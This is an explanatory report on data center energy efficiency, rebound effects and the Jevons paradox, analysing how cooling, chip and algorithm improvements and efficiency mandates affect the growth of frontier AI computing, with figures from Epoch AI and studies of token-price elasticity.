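# Data center efficiency, rebound effects and the pace of frontier AI scaling

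## Data center efficiency, rebound and the growth of frontier AI

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Its energy efficiency is the amount of useful computing it does per unit of electricity. Efficiency has become an AI policy issue because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), now rely on sites that need as much electricity as a large city. Some governments have responded with efficiency mandates, which legally require data centers to meet standards such as a cap on wasted electricity.

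People disagree about how efficiency gains affect the growth of AI, partly because they confuse the total electricity that data centers consume with the computing that frontier developers can get. The two need not move in the same direction, since a data center that wastes less electricity can use less of it overall and still do more computing.

### From the grid connection to the chip

A large data center gets its electricity from a high-voltage grid connection or from generators on the site. Its power limit is the most it can draw from these sources combined. Transformers step the voltage down to a level the equipment can use. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that carries the load when the grid fails until backup generators start, and then through switchgear and cabling to the server racks. Each step loses some energy as heat.

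Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which a cooling system has to remove. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), modern data centers run a liquid coolant through metal plates to absorb the servers' heat. The coolant then leaves the rack and passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The pumps, fans and chillers that do this work also use electricity.

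IT power is the electricity that reaches a data center's servers, storage and networking equipment. The standard measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity entering the data center divided by its IT power. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) at a PUE of 1.25 delivers 80 MW to computing, and the other 20 MW goes to cooling, conversion losses and lighting. The lowest possible PUE is 1.0, which means all the electricity reaches the IT equipment.

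Power usage effectiveness (PUE) varies a good deal between data centers. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that the American average was 1.45 in 2024, but only 1.145 for facilities with AI equipment. Both figures are modeled averages over a year. An operator working out how many chips will fit under a power limit has to plan for the most demanding hour, when the ratio is higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses a "peak PUE" of 1.4 for frontier data centers, based on the average of two industry estimates, 1.44 and 1.35.

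Not all IT power reaches the AI chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the remaining overheads from Nvidia's published designs. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site drawing 100 MW at full load has about 71 MW of IT power. Network switches and management computers use some of that, leaving about 63 MW for the AI servers. Inside the servers, ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips use about 22 MW, leaving about 41 MW for the AI chips. Real sites vary around these figures because air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ twofold in efficiency. PUE accounts for the 29 MW lost before the computing equipment, but not for the 30 MW of IT power that doesn't reach the AI chips.

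### Facilities, schedules and chips

Data centers can get more computing out of their electricity in three ways, and the differences between them matter for everything that follows.

PUE measures facility efficiency, which covers cooling and power delivery. Operators improve this efficiency with liquid cooling, warmer cooling water and power equipment with lower conversion losses. For the same total power, better facilities can increase IT power by at most 25% at a site with a PUE of 1.25, and by at most 14.5% at a site with a PUE of 1.145.

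Scheduling efficiency concerns how busy the chips and power equipment are. An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rated maximum power, according to measurements used by Smith and colleagues. They assumed that servers training models run at 80% of their computing capability on average, while servers answering users' requests (inference) reach only 20% by 2030. Companies have to buy enough inference servers to meet peak demand, so many sit idle at other times. A server that ran at its rated power for a fifth of the time and idled for the rest would average 36% of that power, with idling accounting for 16 of those 36 percentage points. The utilization figures come from conversations with industry experts, and Smith and colleagues had no verifiable data to test them against.

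Whole sites also have slack. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, because operators hold capacity in reserve against failures and maintenance. Moving work from busy hours to quiet ones would let a site do more with the connection it already has.

Chip and software efficiency is how much computing the chips do with the electricity they receive. This performance per watt rises with each generation of chips, and software raises it further. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer calculations. Developers have also shortened the numbers used in AI models' arithmetic, since halving the number of digits roughly doubles what a chip can process. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to shorten them further.

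Efficiency mandates mostly address facilities, typically by setting a maximum PUE. This appeals to regulators because they can compute the ratio from two electricity meters, without anyone having to agree on what counts as useful computing. But PUE does not change when an operator replaces old chips with new ones that do twice the work per watt, or lets half the servers idle.

The choice of target also matters because frontier sites have less to gain from it than others. Mytton (2026) points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the major AI labs ran their models in modern cloud facilities from the start, never in the inefficient server rooms of ordinary companies. The largest historical savings were therefore already behind them, and Mytton expects future gains to come from chips, models, utilization and scheduling. The average of 1.145 for American AI facilities supports this. The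 peak figures leave more room for improvement, though, and the peak is what matters at a site that has reached its power limit.

### Rebound and backfire

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*, a book on how long Britain's coal would last. He observed that British coal consumption had risen after James Watt improved the steam engine to do the same work with less coal. Steam power became cheaper, so more industries adopted it. Jevons concluded that Britain could not count on better engines to save its coal.

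Economists now treat this as the extreme case of a common pattern called the rebound effect, in which people use a service more when it becomes more efficient. Rebound is measured as the share of the expected energy saving that is lost to this extra use. When it exceeds 100%, total energy use rises, which is called backfire or the Jevons paradox.

Suppose an AI service uses 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and better chips halve the electricity each request needs. With the same number of requests, consumption would fall to 50 gigawatt-hours. But the service is now cheaper to run, so the company lowers its price and requests rise by 40%, which brings consumption to 70 gigawatt-hours. The expected saving was 50 gigawatt-hours and the actual saving is 30, so the rebound is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If requests had instead risen to 2.5 times the original number, consumption would have reached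 125 gigawatt-hours, a rebound of 150%, which counts as backfire.

With the example's 40% rebound, the efficiency gain cut electricity use by 30% but raised the number of requests by 40%. The number of requests matters more to anyone worried about the pace of AI development, and it rises under any rebound above zero. Evidence that rebound in data centers is below 100% would therefore reassure people concerned about the grid but do little to show that efficiency restrains AI.

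Rising electricity use does not prove backfire either. Smith and colleagues found that growth in demand for computing has more than offset the efficiency gains of successive hardware generations, so data centers' electricity use keeps climbing. But demand for AI might have grown nearly as fast with less efficient chips. Measuring rebound requires estimating what consumption would have been without the efficiency gains, which a chart of consumption over time does not show.

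### How fast frontier AI is growing

Frontier scaling is the growth in the computing that frontier developers use to train and run their models. Developers rarely publish full figures for this, so researchers track quantities they can estimate from outside the companies.

One is the size of the largest site. Epoch AI estimates the IT power of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, sometimes inferring it from visible cooling equipment. It reckons that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year. Google's site at Papillion held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle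 site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had reached about 1,037 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should pass 2,200 MW in 2028.

Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster than its power. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that this capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Dividing that by the 2.3-fold annual growth in power gives roughly 1.4, so each megawatt at the leading sites supports about 40% more computing every year. Individual sites can differ widely from this trend. In March 2026, New Carlisle had 910 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of about 690,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip commonly used as the unit of comparison. Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has only slightly more power, about 946 MW,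 but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

The 40% also matches chip specifications. The leading AI chips have improved in performance per watt by about 40% a year, which doubles it in roughly two years. A broader set of chips has improved by 26% a year, according to a white paper by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI. Epoch AI observes that performance per dollar has improved at about the same pace as performance per watt, so power use per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat. Total power use then follows total spending on chips, even as the chips become more efficient.

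The usual measure of industry-wide growth is the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Chip sales are an imperfect guide to frontier scaling because, in Epoch AI's judgment, most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. Frontier developers' computing power could grow faster than the industry's if they took a larger share of the total.

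The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fastest of all, about fivefold a year since 2020 by the estimate in Epoch AI's dashboard. The power that training runs draw has grown more slowly, about 2.2 times a year. The white paper with EPRI attributes the difference to chips that do more work per watt each year and to training runs that last 26% to 50% longer each year, which spreads the same work over more days. Growth of 4.5 times in computing, divided by 1.4 for better chips and 1.4 for longer runs, comes to about 2.3. The white paper projects that run lengths will grow by only 10% to 20% a year, since companies in a fast-moving field do not want to wait many months for a result. Power demand would then have to rise faster, or computing would have to grow more slowly.

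### Slower or faster

People who expect efficiency to slow the buildout are mainly thinking of mandates. A mandate raises costs, because better cooling and power equipment is expensive, and causes delay, because developers have to change their designs and regulators have to check them. A developer may also have to give up a site where the standard is hard to meet, such as one in a hot climate. Delay matters at the present pace because the power of the record site doubles every ten months. A company that loses three months comes online when the record is about 23% higher than it was on the planned date.

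The rival answer is that efficiency speeds the buildout by freeing power and money. Lowering a 100 MW site's PUE from 1.25 to 1.15 raises its IT power from 80 MW to 87 MW, enough for almost 9% more chips on the same grid connection. The record site's power grows by that percentage in about five weeks. The gain is small, but it requires no new grid connection. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as the bottleneck that has driven AI companies to generate their own power on site, usually from natural gas. The money matters less because energy costs little relative to the hardware.

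This second answer assumes that electricity is the binding constraint, the input that limits how much computing gets built, but other inputs can be scarcer. Epoch AI describes high-bandwidth memory, a costly component of every leading AI chip, as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. A developer who cannot buy more chips cannot add computing with the 7 MW that better cooling frees.

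## Theory: when an efficiency gain adds computing power

How an efficiency gain affects a developer's computing power depends on which input the developer is short of. A data center that supplies 100 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.3 draws 130 MW in total. If better cooling and power equipment lowers the PUE to 1.1, the same chips need only 110 MW. The expected saving is 20 MW, or about 15% of the site's electricity.

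Whether the saving lasts depends on how much IT power the operator then adds. A developer short of electricity will add a lot, one short of money will add very little, and one short of chips will add none.

### Short of electricity

Suppose the site's power limit is 130 MW and the developer has more chips than it can plug in. The operator will add chips until the site draws 130 MW again. At a PUE of 1.1, that happens when IT power reaches 130 ÷ 1.1, or 118.2 MW. Of the 20 MW that the new equipment freed, 18.2 MW runs additional chips and 1.8 MW covers their cooling and conversion losses. If the added chips are like the old ones, computing rises by

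old PUE ÷ new PUE − 1 = 1.3 ÷ 1.1 − 1 ≈ 18%.

The power limit cancels out of the formula, so the gain is 18% at a site of any size.

The expected saving was 20 MW and the actual saving is zero, so the rebound is 100%. This happens because the site's power is limited and the developer has a use for more computing. The site cannot draw more than 130 MW, so backfire would require new power connections that the developer would not otherwise have sought. Better efficiency gives developers some reason to seek them, since each new megawatt now supports 18% more chips, but this arithmetic does not measure how strong that incentive is.

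The formula requires the peak PUE, because a cooling system that uses cold outside air in winter may lower the annual average substantially but free no capacity on the hottest afternoon of the year. The annual average is the right figure for calculating electricity bills and annual consumption.

### Short of money

Now suppose the developer can get all the electricity and chips it wants at the going price, and its budget decides how much it buys. Let *s* be electricity's share of the cost of computing and η the price elasticity of demand. If each unit of computing needs 1% less electricity, its cost falls by only *s* × 1%, because electricity is only part of the cost. Buyers respond by using η × *s* × 1% more computing. The efficiency gain cuts electricity use by 1% and the extra computing adds back η × *s* × 1%, so for small changes

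rebound ≈ *s* × η,

and backfire requires an elasticity above 1/*s*.

The result therefore depends on the size of *s*, which is small for AI. Epoch AI has modeled the annual cost of an American data center with 1 gigawatt of IT power, filled with Nvidia's GB200 servers. The total, including the purchase cost of chips and buildings spread over their working lives, is $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power. The model assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and a utilization rate of 71%. Those inputs imply an annual electricity bill of about $0.59 million per megawatt, or 7% of the total.

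Electricity's share of the site's annual cost depends on how long the chips and servers are assumed to last. If they last only three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls to 4.5%. If they last seven years, the cost is $7 billion and the share is 8.4%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses a separate financial model and puts electricity below 5% of annual revenue for a 100 MW American site. It also cites an estimate by the investment firm New Street Research that depreciation of IT equipment costs about seven times as much as electricity.

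At the example's starting PUE of 1.3, electricity's share in Epoch AI's model would be slightly higher, just under 8%. The site would cost about $858 million a year to run, including $67 million for electricity. Lowering the PUE to 1.1 saves $10.4 million, which is 1.2% of the total. A developer with a fixed budget could spend that money on another 1.2 MW of IT power. The site would then draw 111.3 MW, saving 18.7 MW of the expected 20 MW, for a rebound of about 7%. (The formula gives 8%, since it ignores the fact that the added chips also run at the lower PUE.)

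A fixed budget corresponds to an elasticity of 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects studies of cloud computing that put the elasticity at roughly 0.5 to 1.2, which would make the rebound 4% to 9%. Backfire would require an elasticity of about 14, with buyers demanding over 18% more computing when its cost fell by 1.2%.

Higher electricity prices lower this threshold. Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At triple the price, with other costs unchanged, electricity would make up about a fifth of the cost of computing, and backfire would need an elasticity of about five, which is still far above the published estimates.

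So when money is what limits computing, more efficient facilities save nearly all the electricity engineers expect and add almost no computing. The saving is also trivial compared with the growth in frontier developers' budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it rises by 1.2% in about three days.

### Short of chips

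A developer that has already installed every chip it can obtain gains no computing from a lower PUE. IT power stays at 100 MW, total draw falls from 130 MW to 110 MW, and the rebound is zero. The site saves the full 20 MW for as long as the shortage lasts. When more chips arrive, the operator can run them on the spare capacity and get the delayed gain in computing.

The table shows how a fall in PUE from 1.3 to 1.1 affects the example site under each constraint. The money row assumes a fixed budget.

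| Binding constraint | IT power | Total draw | Change in computing | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 118.2 MW | 130 MW | +18% | 100% |
| Money | 101.2 MW | 111.3 MW | +1.2% | 7% |
| Chips | 100 MW | 110 MW | none | 0% |

Real developers can fall between the rows of the table. If the site is at its power limit but the developer can get only 5% more chips, IT power rises to 105 MW and total draw is 115.5 MW, a rebound of about 28%. The constraint can also change during a project, and developers can face different constraints at the same time. The case studies consider which constraint binds most often today.

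An efficiency gain may also affect one developer differently from the industry as a whole. If chip factories are at full capacity, the extra chips at a more efficient site are chips that another buyer does not get. World computing power then rises only if those chips would otherwise have sat unused for lack of electricity. Frontier developers can still gain computing power if the more efficient sites are theirs and the buyers who get fewer chips are not frontier developers.

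### What the gain is worth in time

An 18% increase sounds substantial, but frontier computing grows so fast that it helps to convert the gain into time. If capacity doubles every ten months, the pace that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives for the record site's power, the time it takes to grow by a given ratio is

10 months × log₂(old PUE ÷ new PUE),

which for a fall from 1.3 to 1.1 comes to 2.4 months. A power-limited developer that makes the improvement reaches any given level of computing about 2.4 months sooner than it otherwise would. Other measures of growth give similar answers: 1.7 months at the seven-month doubling of the record site's computing capacity, and 2.2 at the nine-month doubling of AI chip sales.

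The developer gets this benefit only once. Its computing power stays 18% higher than it would have been without the improvement, but grows no faster than before, so a year later the lead is still 2.4 months. To widen the lead, the PUE would have to keep falling, and it cannot fall below 1.0. Going from 1.1 to 1.0 would add only 10% to computing power, a lead of 1.4 months.

Many large sites are already near that point. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill et al., 2025) reports that the PUE of the largest operators' data centers has plateaued at around 1.1. Power-limited sites have somewhat more to gain, since cutting the peak PUE from Epoch AI's planning figure of 1.4 to 1.1 would allow 27% more computing, or about three and a half months of growth.

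Chips and algorithms are not close to a comparable limit. The leading chips gain 40% in performance per watt each year, so every six months they match the entire gain from cutting PUE from 1.3 to 1.1. Algorithms are improving even faster, according to a 2025 Epoch AI essay on algorithmic progress. It reported that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, algorithms match the PUE gain in under two months. Wiesner and colleagues argue that hardware is also approaching physical limits and that each further improvement will be harder and costlier. That may eventually slow chip progress, but it doesn't set a fixed limit as the definition of PUE does.

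Better chips and algorithms also reduce more of the cost of computing than better facilities do. A better cooling system reduces only the electricity bill. An algorithm that halves the calculations needed for a task also halves the electricity, chips, floor space and maintenance. The full cost falls by half, so *s* in the rebound formula is effectively 1. Rebound then equals the elasticity, and an elasticity above 1 is enough to cause backfire. Much the same holds for new generations of chips, because performance per dollar has improved about as fast as performance per watt.

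An elasticity of 1.2 would therefore produce backfire when algorithms improve, but a rebound of less than 10% when cooling improves at a site limited by money. Evidence about one kind of efficiency gain is thus of little use for predicting the effect of the other, yet much of the published argument about AI and Jevons does not distinguish between them.

### Efficiency that governments require

The calculations so far assume that improving the site's efficiency doesn't delay it or cost the operator more than the improvement is worth. An efficiency mandate may violate both assumptions, or it may change nothing.

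A developer short of power has a strong reason to lower its PUE, since it can add 18% more chips without waiting for a larger connection. In Epoch AI's cost model, filling the freed capacity at the example site would cost about $144 million a year, and developers whose chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of power have good reason to spend it. If a government requires a PUE that the developer was going to reach anyway, the rule does not cause the extra computing. A mandate has an effect only where the operator had judged the improvement not worth making, perhaps because chips were scarce, the site was old or its tenants paid the electricity bill.

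Where the rule does change what operators build, it can cost more than the electricity it saves. The example site saves $10.4 million a year. Epoch AI counts the annual cost of buildings as 13% of their purchase price, so the saving justifies about $80 million of extra equipment. If the equipment costs more than that, the rule makes computing more expensive, though even at $160 million the site's total annual cost would rise by only about 1.2%.

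Delay is the greater risk. For a power-limited developer, the break-even delay in opening a site equals the time value of the gain. If the rule lowers PUE from 1.3 to 1.1, the break-even is between two and three months, after which the developer has less computing than its old schedule would have provided. The break-even is about five days for a developer with a fixed budget and zero for one short of chips, since any delay there is a pure loss.

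The break-even delay is shorter for sites that are already more efficient. Moving a power-limited site from a PUE of 1.145, the American average for facilities with AI equipment, to 1.1 would raise computing by about 4%, enough to justify a delay of two and a half weeks. A permitting review could easily take longer. A rule that operators can meet with standard equipment, and that inspectors check after the site opens, might cause no delay.

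These figures measure a developer against the trend in frontier computing, but an investor would do the sum in dollars. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100 MW American site $178 million of its value over its life, and a one-year delay costs $543 million. In their model, cooling a site in a hot climate rather than a cool one such as Finland's costs an extra $60 million, the same as four to six weeks of delay. They warn that their delay results "may be spiky", because the model counts cash flows by the year and a short delay can push a large chip purchase into the next one.

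The $60 million comes from higher cooling bills, but a site at its power limit has more at stake than its bills. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value the whole site at roughly $10 billion. They note that most costs scale with IT capacity. If revenue does too, 18% more computing on the same connection would be worth about $1.8 billion, enough to cover more than three years of delay.

The gap between three years and 2.4 months comes from how each calculation treats time. The financial model discounts future revenue at about 6% a year, while the power of the record site more than doubles every year. An investor who wants rent from the chips can wait for a better building, but a frontier developer trying to train a stronger model before its rivals cannot. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves list the compounding advantage of training a stronger model first among the reasons that speed matters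 so much.

Governments could also limit electricity directly. Wiesner and colleagues recommend caps on resource use, such as a ceiling on the energy available to data centers for AI, along with taxes that charge energy-intensive uses for their environmental cost. They are right that a cap limits total use by definition, but it also makes electricity the binding constraint, so every later efficiency gain goes into more computing. Under a fixed cap, computing could still grow by 40% a year from better chips alone. A tax restrains demand by making computing more expensive. It also raises electricity's share of the cost of computing, which makes later efficiency gains worth more to the developer. A tax that doubled the price of electricity would raise that share at the example site from about 8% to 15%.

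### Rebound in the debate about AI

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) is the best-known statement of the rebound argument for AI. It responds to a prediction by David Patterson and colleagues that the carbon footprint of training AI models would level off and then shrink as models, chips and data centers improved. Luccioni and colleagues reply that a more efficient model need not lower total consumption, and they call an increase "highly plausible". They argue that cheaper AI attracts more use, that people spend the savings on other products that use energy, and that a general-purpose technology can create whole new industries.

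Luccioni and colleagues offer two observations as evidence of direct rebound. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though each generation was more efficient. Data centers' average PUE has also fallen while their energy use has risen. Neither observation shows how much energy data centers would have used without the efficiency gains, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave companies ample reason to buy chips at almost any level of efficiency. Luccioni and colleagues themselves acknowledge that because companies have built AI into so many products, it is hard to separate the growth AI caused from growth that was coming anyway.

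Chips have become both cheaper and more energy-efficient per unit of computing, so an elasticity slightly above 1 would be enough for backfire, and rising shipments are at least consistent with that. The PUE comparison is weak evidence. At power-limited sites, a lower PUE doesn't change electricity use. At sites limited by money, it lowers electricity use unless the elasticity reaches about 14. Falling PUE can hardly have caused the rise in data centers' electricity use, so other sources of demand must explain it. The same objection applies to *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI*, a 2026 analysis of European rules, insofar as it blames efficiency ratios such as PUE for spurring growth in the largest data centers. It is right on the narrower point that neither PUE nor the equivalent ratio for water reflects changes in demand.

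*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) goes further than Luccioni and colleagues, describing better hardware and algorithms as enabling AI's growing impacts more than remedying them. Wiesner and colleagues offer an explanation. Demand for earlier uses of computing, such as search and video streaming, eventually leveled off because human attention is limited, so efficiency could catch up. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps, perform better the more computing they get, so developers can put every saving back into longer reasoning and more training. Wiesner and colleagues expect this to happen even if hardware becomes ten times more efficient and software a thousand times more efficient.

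This claim means that the elasticity of demand for AI computing is high and will stay high. It may prove correct, but the absence of a saturation point does not establish it, because extra reasoning brings diminishing improvements and someone has to pay for them. Full reinvestment also does not imply backfire. A developer that puts every dollar it saves back into computing has an elasticity of exactly 1. Its electricity use stays level when an algorithm improves, and falls by about 14% when its cooling improves and money is the constraint.

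Epoch AI's 2025 essay starts with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models drew wide attention in early 2025. V3 matched or beat Meta's large model Llama 3 405B after training on about a tenth of the computing that comparable models used. Some commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox and predicted they would need more.

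The essay agrees with Nadella's conclusion but rejects the analogy. It notes that most studies of modern energy markets find rebound too weak to raise total consumption, so the history of energy does little to support a prediction of backfire. More fundamentally, no economic law makes efficiency raise consumption, and the effect differs between markets. Greater efficiency has often increased water use, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. The outcome for AI depends on whether people shift their spending toward it as it gets cheaper, which would make it what economists call a gross substitute for other goods. For a product that takes a small share of total spending, this is nearly the same as a price elasticity above 1, the threshold for backfire when algorithms or chips improve.

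Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect spending to rise. The first is a performance effect, in which better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding because the same amount of computing yields a stronger model. DeepSeek's main innovations work at very large scale, so developers with huge budgets benefit too, whereas distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, mostly helps others catch up. The second is a substitution effect, in which cheaper and better AI can replace other inputs, above all human labor, and so reach a far larger market. Ostrovsky describes the same pattern in energy use, where developers have more than offset their efficiency savings by training much larger models, which attract more customers.

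The essay supports this with the record of the past decade, when algorithms improved quickly and spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold. This record refutes the idea that better algorithms must reduce spending, but it does not establish how much of the rise they caused.

Epoch AI also points to a counterexample. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, as computing became vastly cheaper, and then declined after the dot-com crash even though prices kept falling. Once most people had the computers and phones they wanted, further price cuts mostly saved them money. Epoch AI accepts that AI could follow the same path if progress stalls at the level of chatbots. If AI can do most human work, spending on computing could instead reach a share of GDP comparable to that of wages, which is about 60% in the United States. Spending has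 so far moved in the direction Epoch AI predicted. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

Neither effect gives much reason to expect backfire from better cooling. A lower PUE does not change how good a model a given training run produces, so it has no performance effect. It lowers the price of AI services by about 1%, so the substitution effect is tiny. Better cooling can add a noticeable amount of computing only through the power limit.

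### Estimates from the wider energy economy

Economists have measured rebound mostly for cars, heating and household appliances. *The Rebound Effect in Road Transport* (2018), a meta-analysis by Dimitropoulos, Oueslati and Sintek, found that drivers with more efficient cars drove further, with an average rebound of 10% to 12% in the short run and 26% to 29% in the long run. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (2016), a review of the wider literature by Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, found little support for backfire but described effects on the whole economy as poorly understood. Those effects appear to be larger, and *Energy Efficiency and Economy-Wide Rebound Effects* (2021), by Brockway and colleagues, concluded that they may erode more than half of the expected savings.

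Backfire thus appears to be uncommon, but the estimates apply only partly to data centers. Fuel is a much larger share of the cost of driving than electricity is of the cost of AI computing. Where money is the constraint, better cooling should therefore cause a smaller rebound than fuel-efficient cars do, unless demand for AI is far more elastic than demand for driving. The estimates may be too low for chips and algorithms. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* cites Ray Galvin's argument that electronics can show large rebounds because cheaper computation makes new applications worth building.

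The energy studies are least informative about a data center at its power limit. A driver who buys a more efficient car could already afford to drive further and mostly chose not to, so the car still saves fuel. The operator of such a data center already wanted more computing but could not get the electricity to run it, so an efficiency gain lets the operator run more. Similarly, a farmer with a fixed allotment of water will often use a better irrigation system to water more land.

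## Price studies: how AI use responds to lower cost

Better chips and algorithms cause backfire only if the price elasticity of demand for AI is above 1. Economists have begun to estimate that elasticity from sales of tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Businesses that build software on AI models usually pay a posted price per million tokens.

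Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models from nearly every major AI company, and which publishes the number of tokens each model processes. Its customers can switch models by editing a single line of code. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, consider them the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use chatbots directly.

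### Falling prices and growing volumes

In 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3. By February 2025 Google was charging $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of cheap models has halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years. The most expensive models show almost no downward trend, because companies keep releasing stronger ones at high prices.

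The price of AI falls much faster when model quality is held fixed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by 71% a year. But customers keep moving to more capable models, so the average price they pay per token falls by only 17% a year.

OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google's volume is 330 times its level of two years ago. If price alone had caused OpenRouter's growth, the elasticity would be about 3 using the price of a given capability and about 19 using the average price paid. Neither number is believable, because in those years OpenRouter also gained customers, models became able to do more, and companies built new products with them, all of which would have raised volume at constant prices.

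Data on business spending have the same problem. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports figures from the corporate card company Ramp showing that token use rose 11.1-fold while the price fell 43%. With an elasticity of 1.1, that price cut would have raised use by only 86%, so something else must explain the remaining sixfold growth.

### Switching between sellers of the same model

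Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to isolate the effect of price by comparing companies that sell the same model. Anyone with enough chips can download an open-source model and charge for access, and some of these models have more than 20 sellers. The sellers' prices differ and change often, while the model's quality stays the same. The method does not work for closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, which cost nearly the same wherever they are sold.

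Demirer and colleagues collected 32,539 observations from 2025, each recording the tokens sold, price, speed and longest accepted text for one seller and model on one day. Comparing all sellers on the same date gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models cost more and also attract more users. Comparing only sellers of the same model gave 1.08. Their preferred calculation, which also controlled for each seller's lasting advantages and anything that affected a model's overall sales on a particular day, gave 1.11. With a standard error of 0.22, the range is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so even this estimate does not clearly exceed 1.

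Demirer and colleagues concluded that their results count against the Jevons paradox in the short run, even though an elasticity of 1.11 might seem to predict mild backfire. A seller that cuts its price takes sales from competitors in addition to gaining any new use. Suppose ten companies each sell 100 tokens of the same model, and one cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more. If nine of the 11 came from its competitors, total use rose by only two tokens. If all ten companies cut their prices by 10%, none would win customers from another, and each would sell about two more tokens than at the start. The elasticity would be 1.1 for one seller but only 0.2 for all of them together.

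The estimate is therefore too high as a guide to the whole market. The preferred calculation also discards the most relevant evidence, because it removes anything that affects all sellers of a model on the same day. If they all cut their prices on the same day and total use doubled, the calculation would ignore the increase. OpenRouter's automatic routing raises the estimate further. When customers do not choose a seller, software that favors low prices chooses for them, so part of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers deciding to use more AI.

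Demirer and colleagues also studied how firms choose models, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which has a different mix of firms. They did not estimate an elasticity from this data. More than half of the firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their use into one. These firms probably respond less to small price differences than OpenRouter's customers do.

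### Choosing between models

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University's Stern School of Business, also covers closed models. Lisk collected 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, from August 2025 to February 2026, on 53 models from 11 companies. The price of an individual model hardly ever changes, so Lisk grouped each company's models as flagship, balanced or value, which produced 20 products whose average prices moved enough to study. However, a group's average price also falls when customers shift to its cheaper models, so the price partly reflects their choices. Lisk used the number and quality of competing products to separate the effect of price on customers' choices from the effect of those choices on price.

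The calculation requires an estimate of how many tokens people buy outside OpenRouter, and nobody publishes that figure. Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the size of OpenRouter and found an elasticity of 0.78. With a market 1.5 times the size of OpenRouter, the elasticity was 1.10, so whether it is above or below 1 depends on the assumed market size.

Both figures measure how use of one product changes when it gets cheaper and its competitors do not. Lisk's model also implies that if every product became 1% cheaper, customers would have no reason to switch between them, and use on OpenRouter would rise by about 0.1%. This is the model's price coefficient times the share of the market outside OpenRouter (0.211 × 0.5). But the model assumes that prices don't affect the size of the whole market in a given week, so the estimate excludes any new uses that lower prices create.

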